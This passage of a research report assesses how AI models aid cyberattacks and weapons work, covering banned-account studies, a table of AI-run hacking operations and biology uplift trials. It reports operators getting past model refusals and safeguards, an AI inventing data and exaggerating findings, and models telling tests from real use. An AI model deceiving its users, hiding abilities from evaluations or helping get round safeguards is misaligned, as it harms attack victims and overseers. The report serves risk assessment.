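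Multiplying the steps' success rates is valid if each rate is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. Experts may find it hard to think that way. Suppose half of all companies are easy targets, where each of six steps works 90% of the time, and half are hard targets, where each works 30% of the time. An expert who gave the average for each step, 60%, would put the chance of completing all six at 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The true rate is 27%, nearly six times as high, because almost every attack that survives the early steps is against an easy target.

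For a real crime, 0.60 is too high and 0.084 has little to do with Mythos Preview. An assessor could use the range result for the stages the range tests and estimates for the other two, which gives 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.29. This still overstates the attacker's chances, because the range had no defenders. In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative harm model, extra attacks on large companies cost $18 billion a year at a success rate of 0.60. The same calculation gives $8.6 billion at 0.29 and $2.5 billion at 0.084.

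### A procedure for an assessor

The two kinds of test are most useful together, because complete runs measure the overall result and single-step tests help explain it. An assessor could use the following procedure to find out whether a new model makes a particular crime more dangerous and which steps still stop attackers.

1. Fix the actor. The invented gang, a lone beginner and a state agency have different weak steps, so a single figure for "attackers" would describe none of them. The assessor should also decide what the actor wants, since a gang has to get paid and a saboteur does not.

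2. List the steps, from choosing a target to cash-out. Mark any that the available tests leave out, which at present usually means getting in, evading a security team and collecting the money. For each step, note the chance of success, the human hours and whether the attacker can try again after failing. A step that works half the time is a serious obstacle if one failure ends the attack and a minor one if retries are free.

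3. Set the baseline. It should include search engines, ordinary hacking tools, hired help and, if the question is what a new release adds, older AI models.

4. Test the person and the AI together. Some participants should get the model and others only the baseline tools, chosen at random as in the human trials on biological tasks, and the model should also run alone. Whole attacks are better for detecting uplift than single steps. Telling the gang's overall 19.1% from 6.4% takes only about 110 trials per group, compared with the nearly 400 needed to detect a small gain at one step. But whole attacks take far longer to run, so an assessor may have to use a shortened chain. The records of failed runs then show where the bottleneck is. In April, Mythos Preview failed the industrial range because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so its failure said little about its skill with industrial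 controls.

5. Check whether the actor can buy the missing step. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of turning stolen data into $50,000, which makes a theft worth $5,000 on average. If a buyer will pay $10,000 for the data, the thief's poor skill at cash-out no longer matters. The assessor should then use the buyer's price and the number of buyers in place of the thief's 10%.

6. Repeat all of this for each new model, and for important updates to old ones. Mythos Preview went from three finished runs to six without a change of name. The assessor should also vary the computing budget, because models on AISI's 32-step range were still improving at the highest budget it tried. A poor result deserves some suspicion even then. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape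 notice until after release.

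## What AI did in recorded hacking operations, 2025 and 2026

Records of real attacks show what criminals and spies have used AI for and what they achieved with it. They are therefore better evidence than cyber ranges, which test what a model can do to a simulated network, on whether attackers have gained more from help with particular steps or from letting AI run a series of steps by itself. Most of the records come from companies that sell AI or security products, and they rarely include how similar attackers fared without AI.

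### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account did and matched the behaviour to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics listed at the time.

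| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Building malicious software | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare an attack, and only 6.5% used it to move through a victim's network. These counts give limited support to the view that AI mainly gives partial help, because they don't measure how much each use helped and the 6.5% has several possible explanations. An attacker can move through a network only after getting in, which the invented gang manages in 40% of its attempts. Anthropic may have closed some accounts before their owners got that far. Other attackers may have done this step by hand or with a different model.

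Attackers' habits changed slightly during the year. In the second six months, attempts to list the user accounts on a system rose by 8.9% and automated removal of data by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The typical account still used Claude for 16 techniques. If these trends continue, more attackers will use AI during the break-in itself, but the changes are small and come from one company's records.

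### A risk score that adds instead of multiplying

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers how clearly the person meant harm, how skilled they seemed and how they avoided detection.
- Vulnerability, also worth up to 35, covers how far the model could enable the harm. Programming interfaces and agentic coding tools, which let the model act for itself, earn the most points.
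- Impact, worth up to 30, covers the actual or possible consequences of AI's involvement.

Security risk formulas usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of the three is missing. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Suppose someone has clear criminal intent and working malware but no known victim, and scores 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact. Multiplying gives zero, while adding gives 60. Anthropic would want to investigate this person before a victim appears. Multiplying would also miss another of the researchers' examples, a beginner who means no harm but happens to produce an exploit that can spread by itself.

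Adding the points for each step is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate, but the researchers accept that the total does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The total also cannot show whether a single hard step still holds attackers back. If the invented gang's cash-out never worked, multiplying would correctly put its income at zero, but adding would lower the score only by the points for that step.

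Neither an attacker's technical skill nor the number of techniques they used predicted the score well. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Skill was part of the score, so the researchers removed it before calculating its correlation with the rest, which was 0.28. Squaring these correlations suggests that each factor accounts for only 7% or 8% of the variation. Using Claude to move through a network was the best single marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

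These results are weaker evidence about autonomy than they seem, because the score counts AI's contribution as part of the danger. An attacker who lets Claude act can score higher than one who only asks it questions, even if both steal the same data. Techniques used inside a victim's network also carry some of the highest weights. The finding that the riskiest attackers use AI for hands-on work in networks therefore follows partly from how the researchers built the score.

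A test for one kind of circularity removed skill from the score. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of the rest hardly changed. A more useful test for this question would remove the points for AI's contribution and check whether the same accounts still ranked highest. Accounts that used only the chat window had about the same risk scores as those that used only agentic tools, even though the scoring rules favour the tools, which suggests that the rules are not the whole explanation.

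The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute the increase to more attackers, including some with little skill, using AI in live operations. They concede that better detection may explain part of it. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so a change in how thoroughly Anthropic investigated could also have affected these shares.

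The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a Chinese espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The researchers conclude that the group stood out because of its scaffolding, which let Claude link the steps and choose what to do next. ATT&CK has no entry for either behaviour, so the 13,873 observations don't include them. The study's claim about autonomy depends more on the investigators' reading of this case than on the count.

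### Eight operations compared

Individual cases show more clearly how people and AI divided the work. Anthropic first described GTG-1002 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which compares it with an extortion case the company had published that August. In November 2026, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* announced the discovery of an agent that turned published security fixes into attacks. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported a third case, described by the security company TrendAI, which involved 44 AI agents.

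Several recent attackers used ARTEX, a free program that gives a model hacking tools and divides an attack among multiple agents. One was Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports findings about the group from the security company CrowdStrike.

| Operation | What AI did | What people did | Reported result | Source |
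|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, August 2025 | Tasks during the intrusions | Directed the operation throughout | Data stolen for extortion | Anthropic |
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | 80–90% of the tactical work | Chose targets and approved the main decisions | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Anthropic |
| Mexican government, 2025–2026 | Studied hundreds of servers and refined exploits | One operator directed every stage | Nine agencies breached | CSIS |
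| GTG-20006, Russian espionage, 2025–2026 | Ran phishing, rebuilt detected malware and extracted data | Refined the agents' instructions and directed intrusions | More than 20 organisations targeted, mail taken from at least eight | Anthropic |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2025–2026 | Nearly all the work in one large theft of access tokens | Set goals and sought payment | Data from thousands of one provider's customers and about 200 of another's | Anthropic |
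| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Planned and carried out intrusions | Chose targets and stepped in at decision points | More than 200 organisations attacked, activity inside nine confirmed | Help Net Security |
| 44 agents, October 2026 | Looked for weaknesses and wrote reports | Unclear | 19 organisations examined, no count of break-ins | NDTV |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Found flaws, wrote exploits and launched them | Set up the system | Stolen data on the server, number of victims unknown | Google |

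The dates are when the activity took place, except for the extortion case, GTG-1002 and exploit_agent, where they are when the report was published. The extortion, Mexican and ShinyHunters cases show that people could do serious damage while still directing the work. The 44-agent operation has the most striking number but the least evidence of harm. TrendAI published it alongside a case in which a human operator used AI to plan and to build tools, and stole property records, passwords and email in one intrusion.

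The level of autonomy can also vary within an operation. In the Russian case, agents set up and ran much of the phishing while the operator mainly refined their instructions. Claude also ran commands inside victims' networks, but under the operator's direction. An assessor could defend rating the autonomy of the whole operation as either high or medium.

### A few minutes of human work

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected GTG-1002, a group it believes was working for the Chinese state. The group was attacking technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose each target, then approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of data to take. According to Guru and colleagues, a person also directed the final download.

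In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find a flaw, write an exploit and break in, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours searching a database and sorting its contents, while a person worked for 5 to 20 minutes. Anthropic estimates that people did 10–20% of the total work.

By the earlier formula, automating 80–90% of the work lets the same people make five to ten times as many attempts. The two examples imply that they could have made even more. At the upper end, one person would spend 30 minutes per victim and could handle 16 in an eight-hour day. But the whole campaign had only about 30 targets and a handful of successes, so approval time probably did not limit it, although Anthropic also cut the campaign short by closing the accounts.

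Claude's mistakes may have been a bigger obstacle. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check every result. This is hard to reconcile with reviews of two to ten minutes, unless the checks were quick or the two examples come from runs that went unusually well. In Demirer and colleagues' theory, handing AI a long run of steps is worthwhile when a person can check the end result with little effort, and a model that invents results makes checking harder.

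The group gave Claude small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own, so a developer who judged requests one at a time would have had trouble recognising the attack. This supports monitoring how an account's requests fit together, whether the main danger is uplift or autonomy.

### Directing the work and doing it

The Mexican breach is the strongest case for the view that partial help from AI is dangerous enough. According to CSIS, one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to study hundreds of servers and refine exploits, and broke into nine agencies. Claude Code refused to help at first, but within 40 minutes the operator had overcome the refusals and begun the live attack. CSIS considers this breach more representative than GTG-1002, which it thinks was probably a state-sponsored group with resources that most criminals lack.

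One person who directed the whole operation apparently breached more organisations than a state group whose AI did most of the work. The state group's targets included large technology companies and banks, which may be harder to enter than the Mexican agencies that the lone operator breached, so the comparison does not show that human direction works better. Nobody knows how many agencies that operator could have breached without AI.

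The two cases may also be more alike than they sound. "Directing every stage" describes who made the decisions, but the argument for watching automation depends on how much of the work AI did. Suppose the operator spent ten minutes choosing each move and AI then did work that would have taken a person an hour and a half. The operator would have directed every stage while AI did 90% of the work, and by the earlier formula the operator could make ten times as many attempts. The published account of the Mexican breach does not give the hours, so automation may still have been what made the attack possible.

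### From a published fix to an attack

The case Google reported comes closest to removing people from the attack. Google's researchers found the software, called exploit_agent, on a server left open to the internet. When a developer published a security fix for a popular web application, exploit_agent compared the old and new code to find the flaw, then wrote and launched an exploit without human approval. According to the Hindustan Times article *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, exploit_agent ran around the clock and attacked sites that had not yet installed the fix.

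The change was quick. In September, Google had not seen any attacker use a fully autonomous pipeline, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In early November, Google's Rohit Nambiar still saw no evidence of hacking with no human in the loop, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Google published its report on exploit_agent on 16 November.

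Even so, exploit_agent automated only part of the operation, from finding a flaw to exploiting it. The server also held stolen data and scripts for exploring a network after a break-in, but the scripts may have needed a person to run them. The victims' records suggest the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, so a person may well have chosen the kind of target. Google has not described any cash-out.

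The harm it caused is also uncertain. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say how many organisations the system affected or establish that one of its exploits led to the theft of the data. The Italian site Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* adds that the published evidence cannot show how many French sites the operator breached. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a note in one of the configuration files called the system a pilot, so it may have been an early trial.

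Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. The era that Google says has arrived therefore seems to be one of simpler attacks on flaws that already have a fix. Site owners who install updates promptly would be much safer from these attacks, though they now have less time to do so.

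Many exploits written by AI do not work. After developers fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of useless exploits for those flaws appeared online. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age that the wider reach of automated campaigns would "likely compensate for any decreases in success rates". The invented gang gained this way when it made 100 times as many attempts at a tenth of its former success rate. But Vanderlee was making a forecast, and nobody has published the success rates needed to test it.

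### Many targets, few confirmed break-ins

Vapor Panda's campaign gives a better idea of how automation affects the number of targets and successful intrusions. The group began using ARTEX on 17 October 2026 and attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over the next 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine of them, or fewer than one in 20. The true number may be higher because CrowdStrike could confirm only the activity it saw.

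Nine break-ins could still be a large gain. If the group could have attacked only 20 organisations by hand in those 11 days, a hypothetical figure, it would have needed to break into 45% of them to match that result. Automation can therefore be worthwhile even if most attempts fail, as Withers and others expect. However, the group may have chosen less valuable targets once attempts took less effort.

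News reports sometimes confuse attacks with break-ins. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* states that Vapor Panda breached about 140 targets, but CrowdStrike confirmed only nine breaches. Using 140 to estimate AI's effect would overstate the confirmed success rate about 15-fold.

Running agents on this scale takes a lot of computing. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents alone processed about 1.4 billion tokens, or short pieces of text. Google called the cost of advanced models and computing one of the main barriers for attackers, and some attackers have responded by stealing access. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, handled cases in which intruders ran up more than $100,000 in charges on a victim's account in a day. Amazon found a campaign in which attackers used stolen access keys to run the AI that searched for more keys.

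### Who supplied the way in

In several of these operations, AI took over only after someone or something else had provided access. The 2025 extortion case began with compromised remote-access connections, and most of the ShinyHunters affiliates' intrusions began with stolen credentials. When Vapor Panda attacked a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent credentials from an old leak. AISI's cyber ranges also leave out the step of gaining initial access.

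The security company Kaspersky described a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America in which the attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed an AI agent, they took three to four days to gain control of administrators' accounts. The agent's reported bursts of work add up to only about six hours, so making it twice as fast would have saved about three hours in an operation of about 18 days. The attackers may have waited on purpose, but either way, AI cannot shorten a delay caused by people.

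A case from May 2026 shows that AI can solve one hard step of an attack and leave another unsolved. Criminals planned a mass attack with an exploit that got around two-factor authentication, the second check that many systems make after a password. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports high confidence that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The evidence includes textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating in the code. But the exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. The criminals' mistakes in implementing it probably also got in the way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

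Many attacks need a password to begin, but this limit may not last, because criminals can buy or collect passwords in bulk and AI is increasing the supply. One ShinyHunters affiliate built an automated system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials developers had left in them. Google describes another attacker whose agents planned and ran a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours.

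GTG-1002 and exploit_agent are exceptions to the pattern because AI looked for a way in. They are also the cases with a low or unknown success rate. Getting in may still be a bottleneck for AI when it isn't given a password, but two cases are too few to be sure.

### What the companies did not see

Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it found and says they "aren't typical misuse". The cases show what some attackers have done with AI, but not how often such attackers succeed, because failed attempts are unlikely to become case studies.

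Each AI company also sees only the use of its own models, and attackers can switch to another company's. In an alert about ARTEX on 13 November 2026, the FBI found that Chinese models, particularly cheap ones from DeepSeek, were the most common in the copies that attackers controlled. Anthropic would have no record of an attack that relied entirely on those models. If better safeguards sent attackers elsewhere, its count of banned accounts could fall while AI-assisted crime rose.

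The record probably overrepresents attackers who are easy to notice. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) explains that ARTEX's bursts of requests and rapid retries stand out in a victim's logs. Google found exploit_agent because its operator had left the server exposed. A careful group that used AI slowly, on its own machines, might appear in none of these reports. If such groups exist, the published cases understate what skilled attackers can do with AI, though they overstate what a typical user achieves.

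Investigations of breaches can give a different impression from investigations of AI accounts. Anthropic finds AI in every case because it starts with people who used Claude. Mandiant investigates organisations that have been broken into, and its March 2026 annual report did not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. That assessment came after the GTG-1002 campaign and suggests that such operations were still a small part of what incident responders were seeing.

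*ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that by November the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar programs. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA dealt with these incidents itself and has no AI model to sell, so its statement is good evidence that attackers now use AI agents regularly. It did not publish a count of the incidents or say how many would have happened without these programs.

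The companies have commercial reasons to stress the danger. In its announcement, Google recommends its own AI security products as the answer, and in its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic argues for using Claude in defence. Their findings may still be true, but outsiders cannot easily check them because the companies hold the logs. CSIS accepted that the GTG-1002 disclosure was significant but still called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". It made that judgement before the autumn of 2026, and Vapor Panda's campaign and exploit_agent have since weakened it. CSIS's narrower point, that people remained central to directing attacks and checking results, still fits most of the cases in the table.

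Some sceptics also work for companies that sell AI. Nicholas Butts, who directs AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, told NDTV that state hackers' experiments with AI were "still far away from the best humans". Microsoft also found that ARTEX uses only existing tools and techniques. Neither point weakens the case for watching automation, which is more about the number of attacks than their quality. Like Murphy and Stone, Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems starts from the scarcity of skilled attackers. He argues that an AI agent can now give an ordinary company the close attention that only valuable targets used to get from attackers.

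Like the rest of the record, speed figures lack a baseline. Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, another Chinese group using ARTEX, went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. How much uplift this shows depends on how long the same group took before it used AI. If it used to take six hours, AI made it more than twice as fast, and if it used to take three days, AI made it more than 24 times as fast.

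Vapor Panda could allow a better comparison, because CrowdStrike was tracking the group before first seeing it use AI. CrowdStrike noted that the group's list of targets had grown since then. If CrowdStrike also published the number of targets and break-ins for a similar period before 17 October, others could compare the same attackers with and without ARTEX. The comparison would be imperfect, since the group might have been planning a larger campaign anyway.

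## Biological and other weapons: where advice helps and where it does not

An AI agent can break into a network by itself, but building a weapon takes physical work that a chatbot cannot do, such as handling laboratory equipment or assembling a rocket. A weapons programme has to plan, acquire materials and equipment, produce the weapon and deliver it. AI can clearly help with planning. The disagreement is over how much advice helps with the later stages, which need facilities, materials and practised people. If it helps little there, even an excellent plan adds little danger, because one failed stage can ruin the project, as in Kremer's O-ring model. If good advice can replace years of laboratory experience, partial help is much more dangerous.

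### Hands-on knowledge

Hands-on knowledge, also called tacit knowledge, is skill learned by doing, which written instructions convey poorly. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but a beginner with the same recipe often can't. Laboratory workers learn to judge by eye whether the cells they grow are healthy.

The best-known argument that a lack of this kind of knowledge holds back weapons programmes comes from the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examined past programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that the right information and expertise did not guarantee success. Results also depended on how managers organised the work and how well the scientists learned from one another. Secrecy was a particular handicap because it limits whom a scientist can ask for help. Her later book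 of the same name draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It argues that specialised knowledge matters more for bioweapons than for other weapons because living organisms behave unpredictably and react to small differences in handling.

On this account, AI would have to replace a working team, which is much harder than supplying facts. A chatbot could still ease one of the problems Ouagrham-Gormley describes, because someone working in secret could consult it without telling a colleague. The AI company might notice, but not if the model ran on the person's own computer. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI overcomes the barrier. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of a podcast with her, new tools create their own problems, which take new expertise to solve.

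### The Aum Shinrikyo case

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the main historical test of this argument outside governments. Its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The cult's biological weapons programme failed, although Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls it the most extensive non-state programme yet discovered.

In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied the cult's biological and chemical weapons efforts with the help of key insiders, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, explained the difference between the two efforts partly by hands-on knowledge. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he thought that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist is closer to following a recipe. If so, written advice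 should help more with some weapons than with others, and a single rating for "weapons" would hide the difference.

One failure is weak evidence about how hard the task is. Even if such programmes succeeded one time in three, a single attempt would be more likely to fail than succeed. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls Aum a key data point because there are so few others. Bleek also found that repeated failures did not deter the cult. A group that keeps trying can learn from its mistakes, so an adviser might help it more by explaining each failure than by helping to write the first plan.

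### Are the barriers overstated?

The historical programmes predate online video and AI, so critics can argue that some of what their scientists learned from colleagues is now easy to find. Some of it may never have been strictly tacit. Holding an instrument steady takes practice, but the experience that tells a scientist why a procedure failed can often be written down. AI models have become good at this second kind of knowledge. Writing for METR (2026), a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial described below notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

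The same trial found that beginners could do more than experts expected. One task was to keep a culture of cells alive and growing, which experts thought people learned mainly from a mentor. More than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded.

Neither point removes the barrier. An expert can act on a correct answer to a troubleshooting question, but a beginner may not know which question to ask. Making a weapon also takes much more than one basic skill. Very few of the same beginners completed the longer sequence of tasks, and the trial did not test Ouagrham-Gormley's claims about management and secrecy.

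### How a randomized uplift trial works

A randomized uplift trial tests what AI adds by comparing similar people with and without it. Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor they are worried about and randomly assign some to use AI, while the rest get only the baseline tools. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and judges who do not know who had AI score the results. Historical cases cannot provide this comparison, because nobody knows how the same people would have done with AI.

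Random assignment makes the two groups similar, on average, in talent, motivation and prior knowledge, so if one group does much better, AI is the likely reason. The researchers also register in advance which result will count, so that they cannot report only the most striking of dozens of measurements.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus. The researchers used a harmless stand-in and gave participants goals but no instructions.

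Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. The registered primary outcome was completion of three core tasks.

### What the 153 novices managed

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio is therefore 0.79, but two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

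The trial was too small because the tasks turned out to be harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a success rate of 6.6% from one twice as high would take about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as took part.

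The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. From this they estimated that AI makes a person 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this sort (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than a preregistered result. It makes a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners unlikely, but it is consistent with both no effect and a substantial one.

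The same model's estimate of the gain for the core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the per-task gain of 1.42 over three tasks would give 2.9 (1.42³). That calculation assumes the tasks are independent, and they may not be, because the same few capable people may succeed at task after task, with or without AI.

Smaller signs of help were more consistent. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the others reached the step. People who get further may eventually succeed given more than eight weeks, so the trial could understate how much AI helps a patient beginner.

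The participants' experience helps explain the modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Some of the advice was wrong, and beginners would have had trouble noticing. Four in ten never showed a model a photograph of their work, though heavier users did no better than light users at the task the researchers could check.

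The trial also left out parts of a real project. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials provided, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one continuous process. As with AISI's cyber ranges, the missing stages could be where most real attempts fail.

Above all, the result describes mid-2025 models. According to the METR post, four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The trial team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, presents the result as a snapshot to compare with later ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still cites the trial as evidence about laboratory work. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so it would be hard to repeat for every model release. The METR post suggests running such trials about twice a year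 to check what the quicker tests seem to show.

### Tests on paper and on screens

Earlier trials tested only planning. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without AI. It found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable experts judged their plans to be. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and some participants lost time when the models refused their requests.

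The same year, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* tested a less restricted version of GPT-4 with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students. AI raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both this study and the previous one are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are so old and the previous study's 15 teams were too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

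More recent computer-based trials have found much more uplift than the laboratory trial did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). About nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

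The figure of 4.16 may overstate the gain because it could be a ratio of odds. It is slightly above the biggest gain that Zhang and colleagues describe on any one set of problems, which is about fourfold. If it is a ratio of odds, a person who got 20% of the answers right without AI would get about 51% right with it, which is still a large gain, at two and a half times as many. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the study had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the novices may have had more time.

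Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, and the models often did better than the novices using them. Under the earlier formula, the better of the two does each step, so the pair should never do worse than the AI alone. Real novices evidently overruled good answers or failed to ask for them. The models' performance alone also helps explain why uplift was so much greater in on-screen tests than in the laboratory. In on-screen tests, a novice could get full credit by submitting the model's answer, but in a laboratory the novice still had to carry it out.

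### Amazon's trial with 527 novices

The largest of these trials covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports Amazon's test of one of its models before release. The 527 participants, who had little or no relevant education, wrote plans for fictional attackers with fixed budgets but did not carry out any part of them. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones AI had contributed to.

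One group of participants planned without AI, another planned with it, and a third planned without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. Gupta and colleagues could therefore separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one. They counted uplift as material only if, for both new and revised plans, AI raised a score by at least a tenth of its range and the gain was statistically significant.

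AI produced material uplift for one of the four kinds of weapon and not for the other three, which included biological weapons. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer produced material uplift when Amazon repeated the test. Experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model's instruction as good as an expert teacher's, depending on the category. Because expert-level instruction was much more common than material uplift, a developer that tested only the quality of a model's answers would have overestimated how much those answers improved people's plans.

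Because the definition is strict, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one. A model that greatly improved new plans but not revised ones would not meet it, and in at least one category the two effects went in opposite directions. The comparison for revised plans is also weakened because nobody revised a plan without AI, so any improvement on the second day may have come partly from having another day to work on the plan.

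A paper exercise also cannot test hands-on knowledge. Experts can judge whether a production stage looks sound, but not whether the beginner could have completed it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say it is unavoidable because no one could ethically let participants carry out the plans.

### Five cases from working laboratories

The trials involved beginners, but the five cases of real AI misuse in biology in Anthropic's September 2026 report all involve working scientists, most of them with links to state-supported research. Claude helped one of them, the avian influenza researcher described earlier, mainly with clerical work.

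In another case, Claude's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and a military institute would have hosted it. The request came through a reseller that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the reseller returned within days and used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude later helped edit write-ups of the same research.

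In the third case, which took about an hour, a customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application, including the hypothesis and experimental design, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The plan was to weaken a virus, and Claude's safeguards did not block the request. Anthropic points out that the findings would be equally useful to someone who wanted to strengthen one. The last two cases involved designing toxins by computer, mostly for stated medical purposes. In one, the scientist told Claude to keep progress reports vague about which toxin and viral protein the work concerned.

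In all five cases, Claude helped with writing, analysis, planning or computational design. Any laboratory work fell to people who already had the training and often the facilities. This is consistent with the view that advice does not replace hands-on knowledge, but it also shows that some of the people asking for advice already have that knowledge. Drafting in an hour what would otherwise take weeks could speed up a research programme that has everything else it needs.

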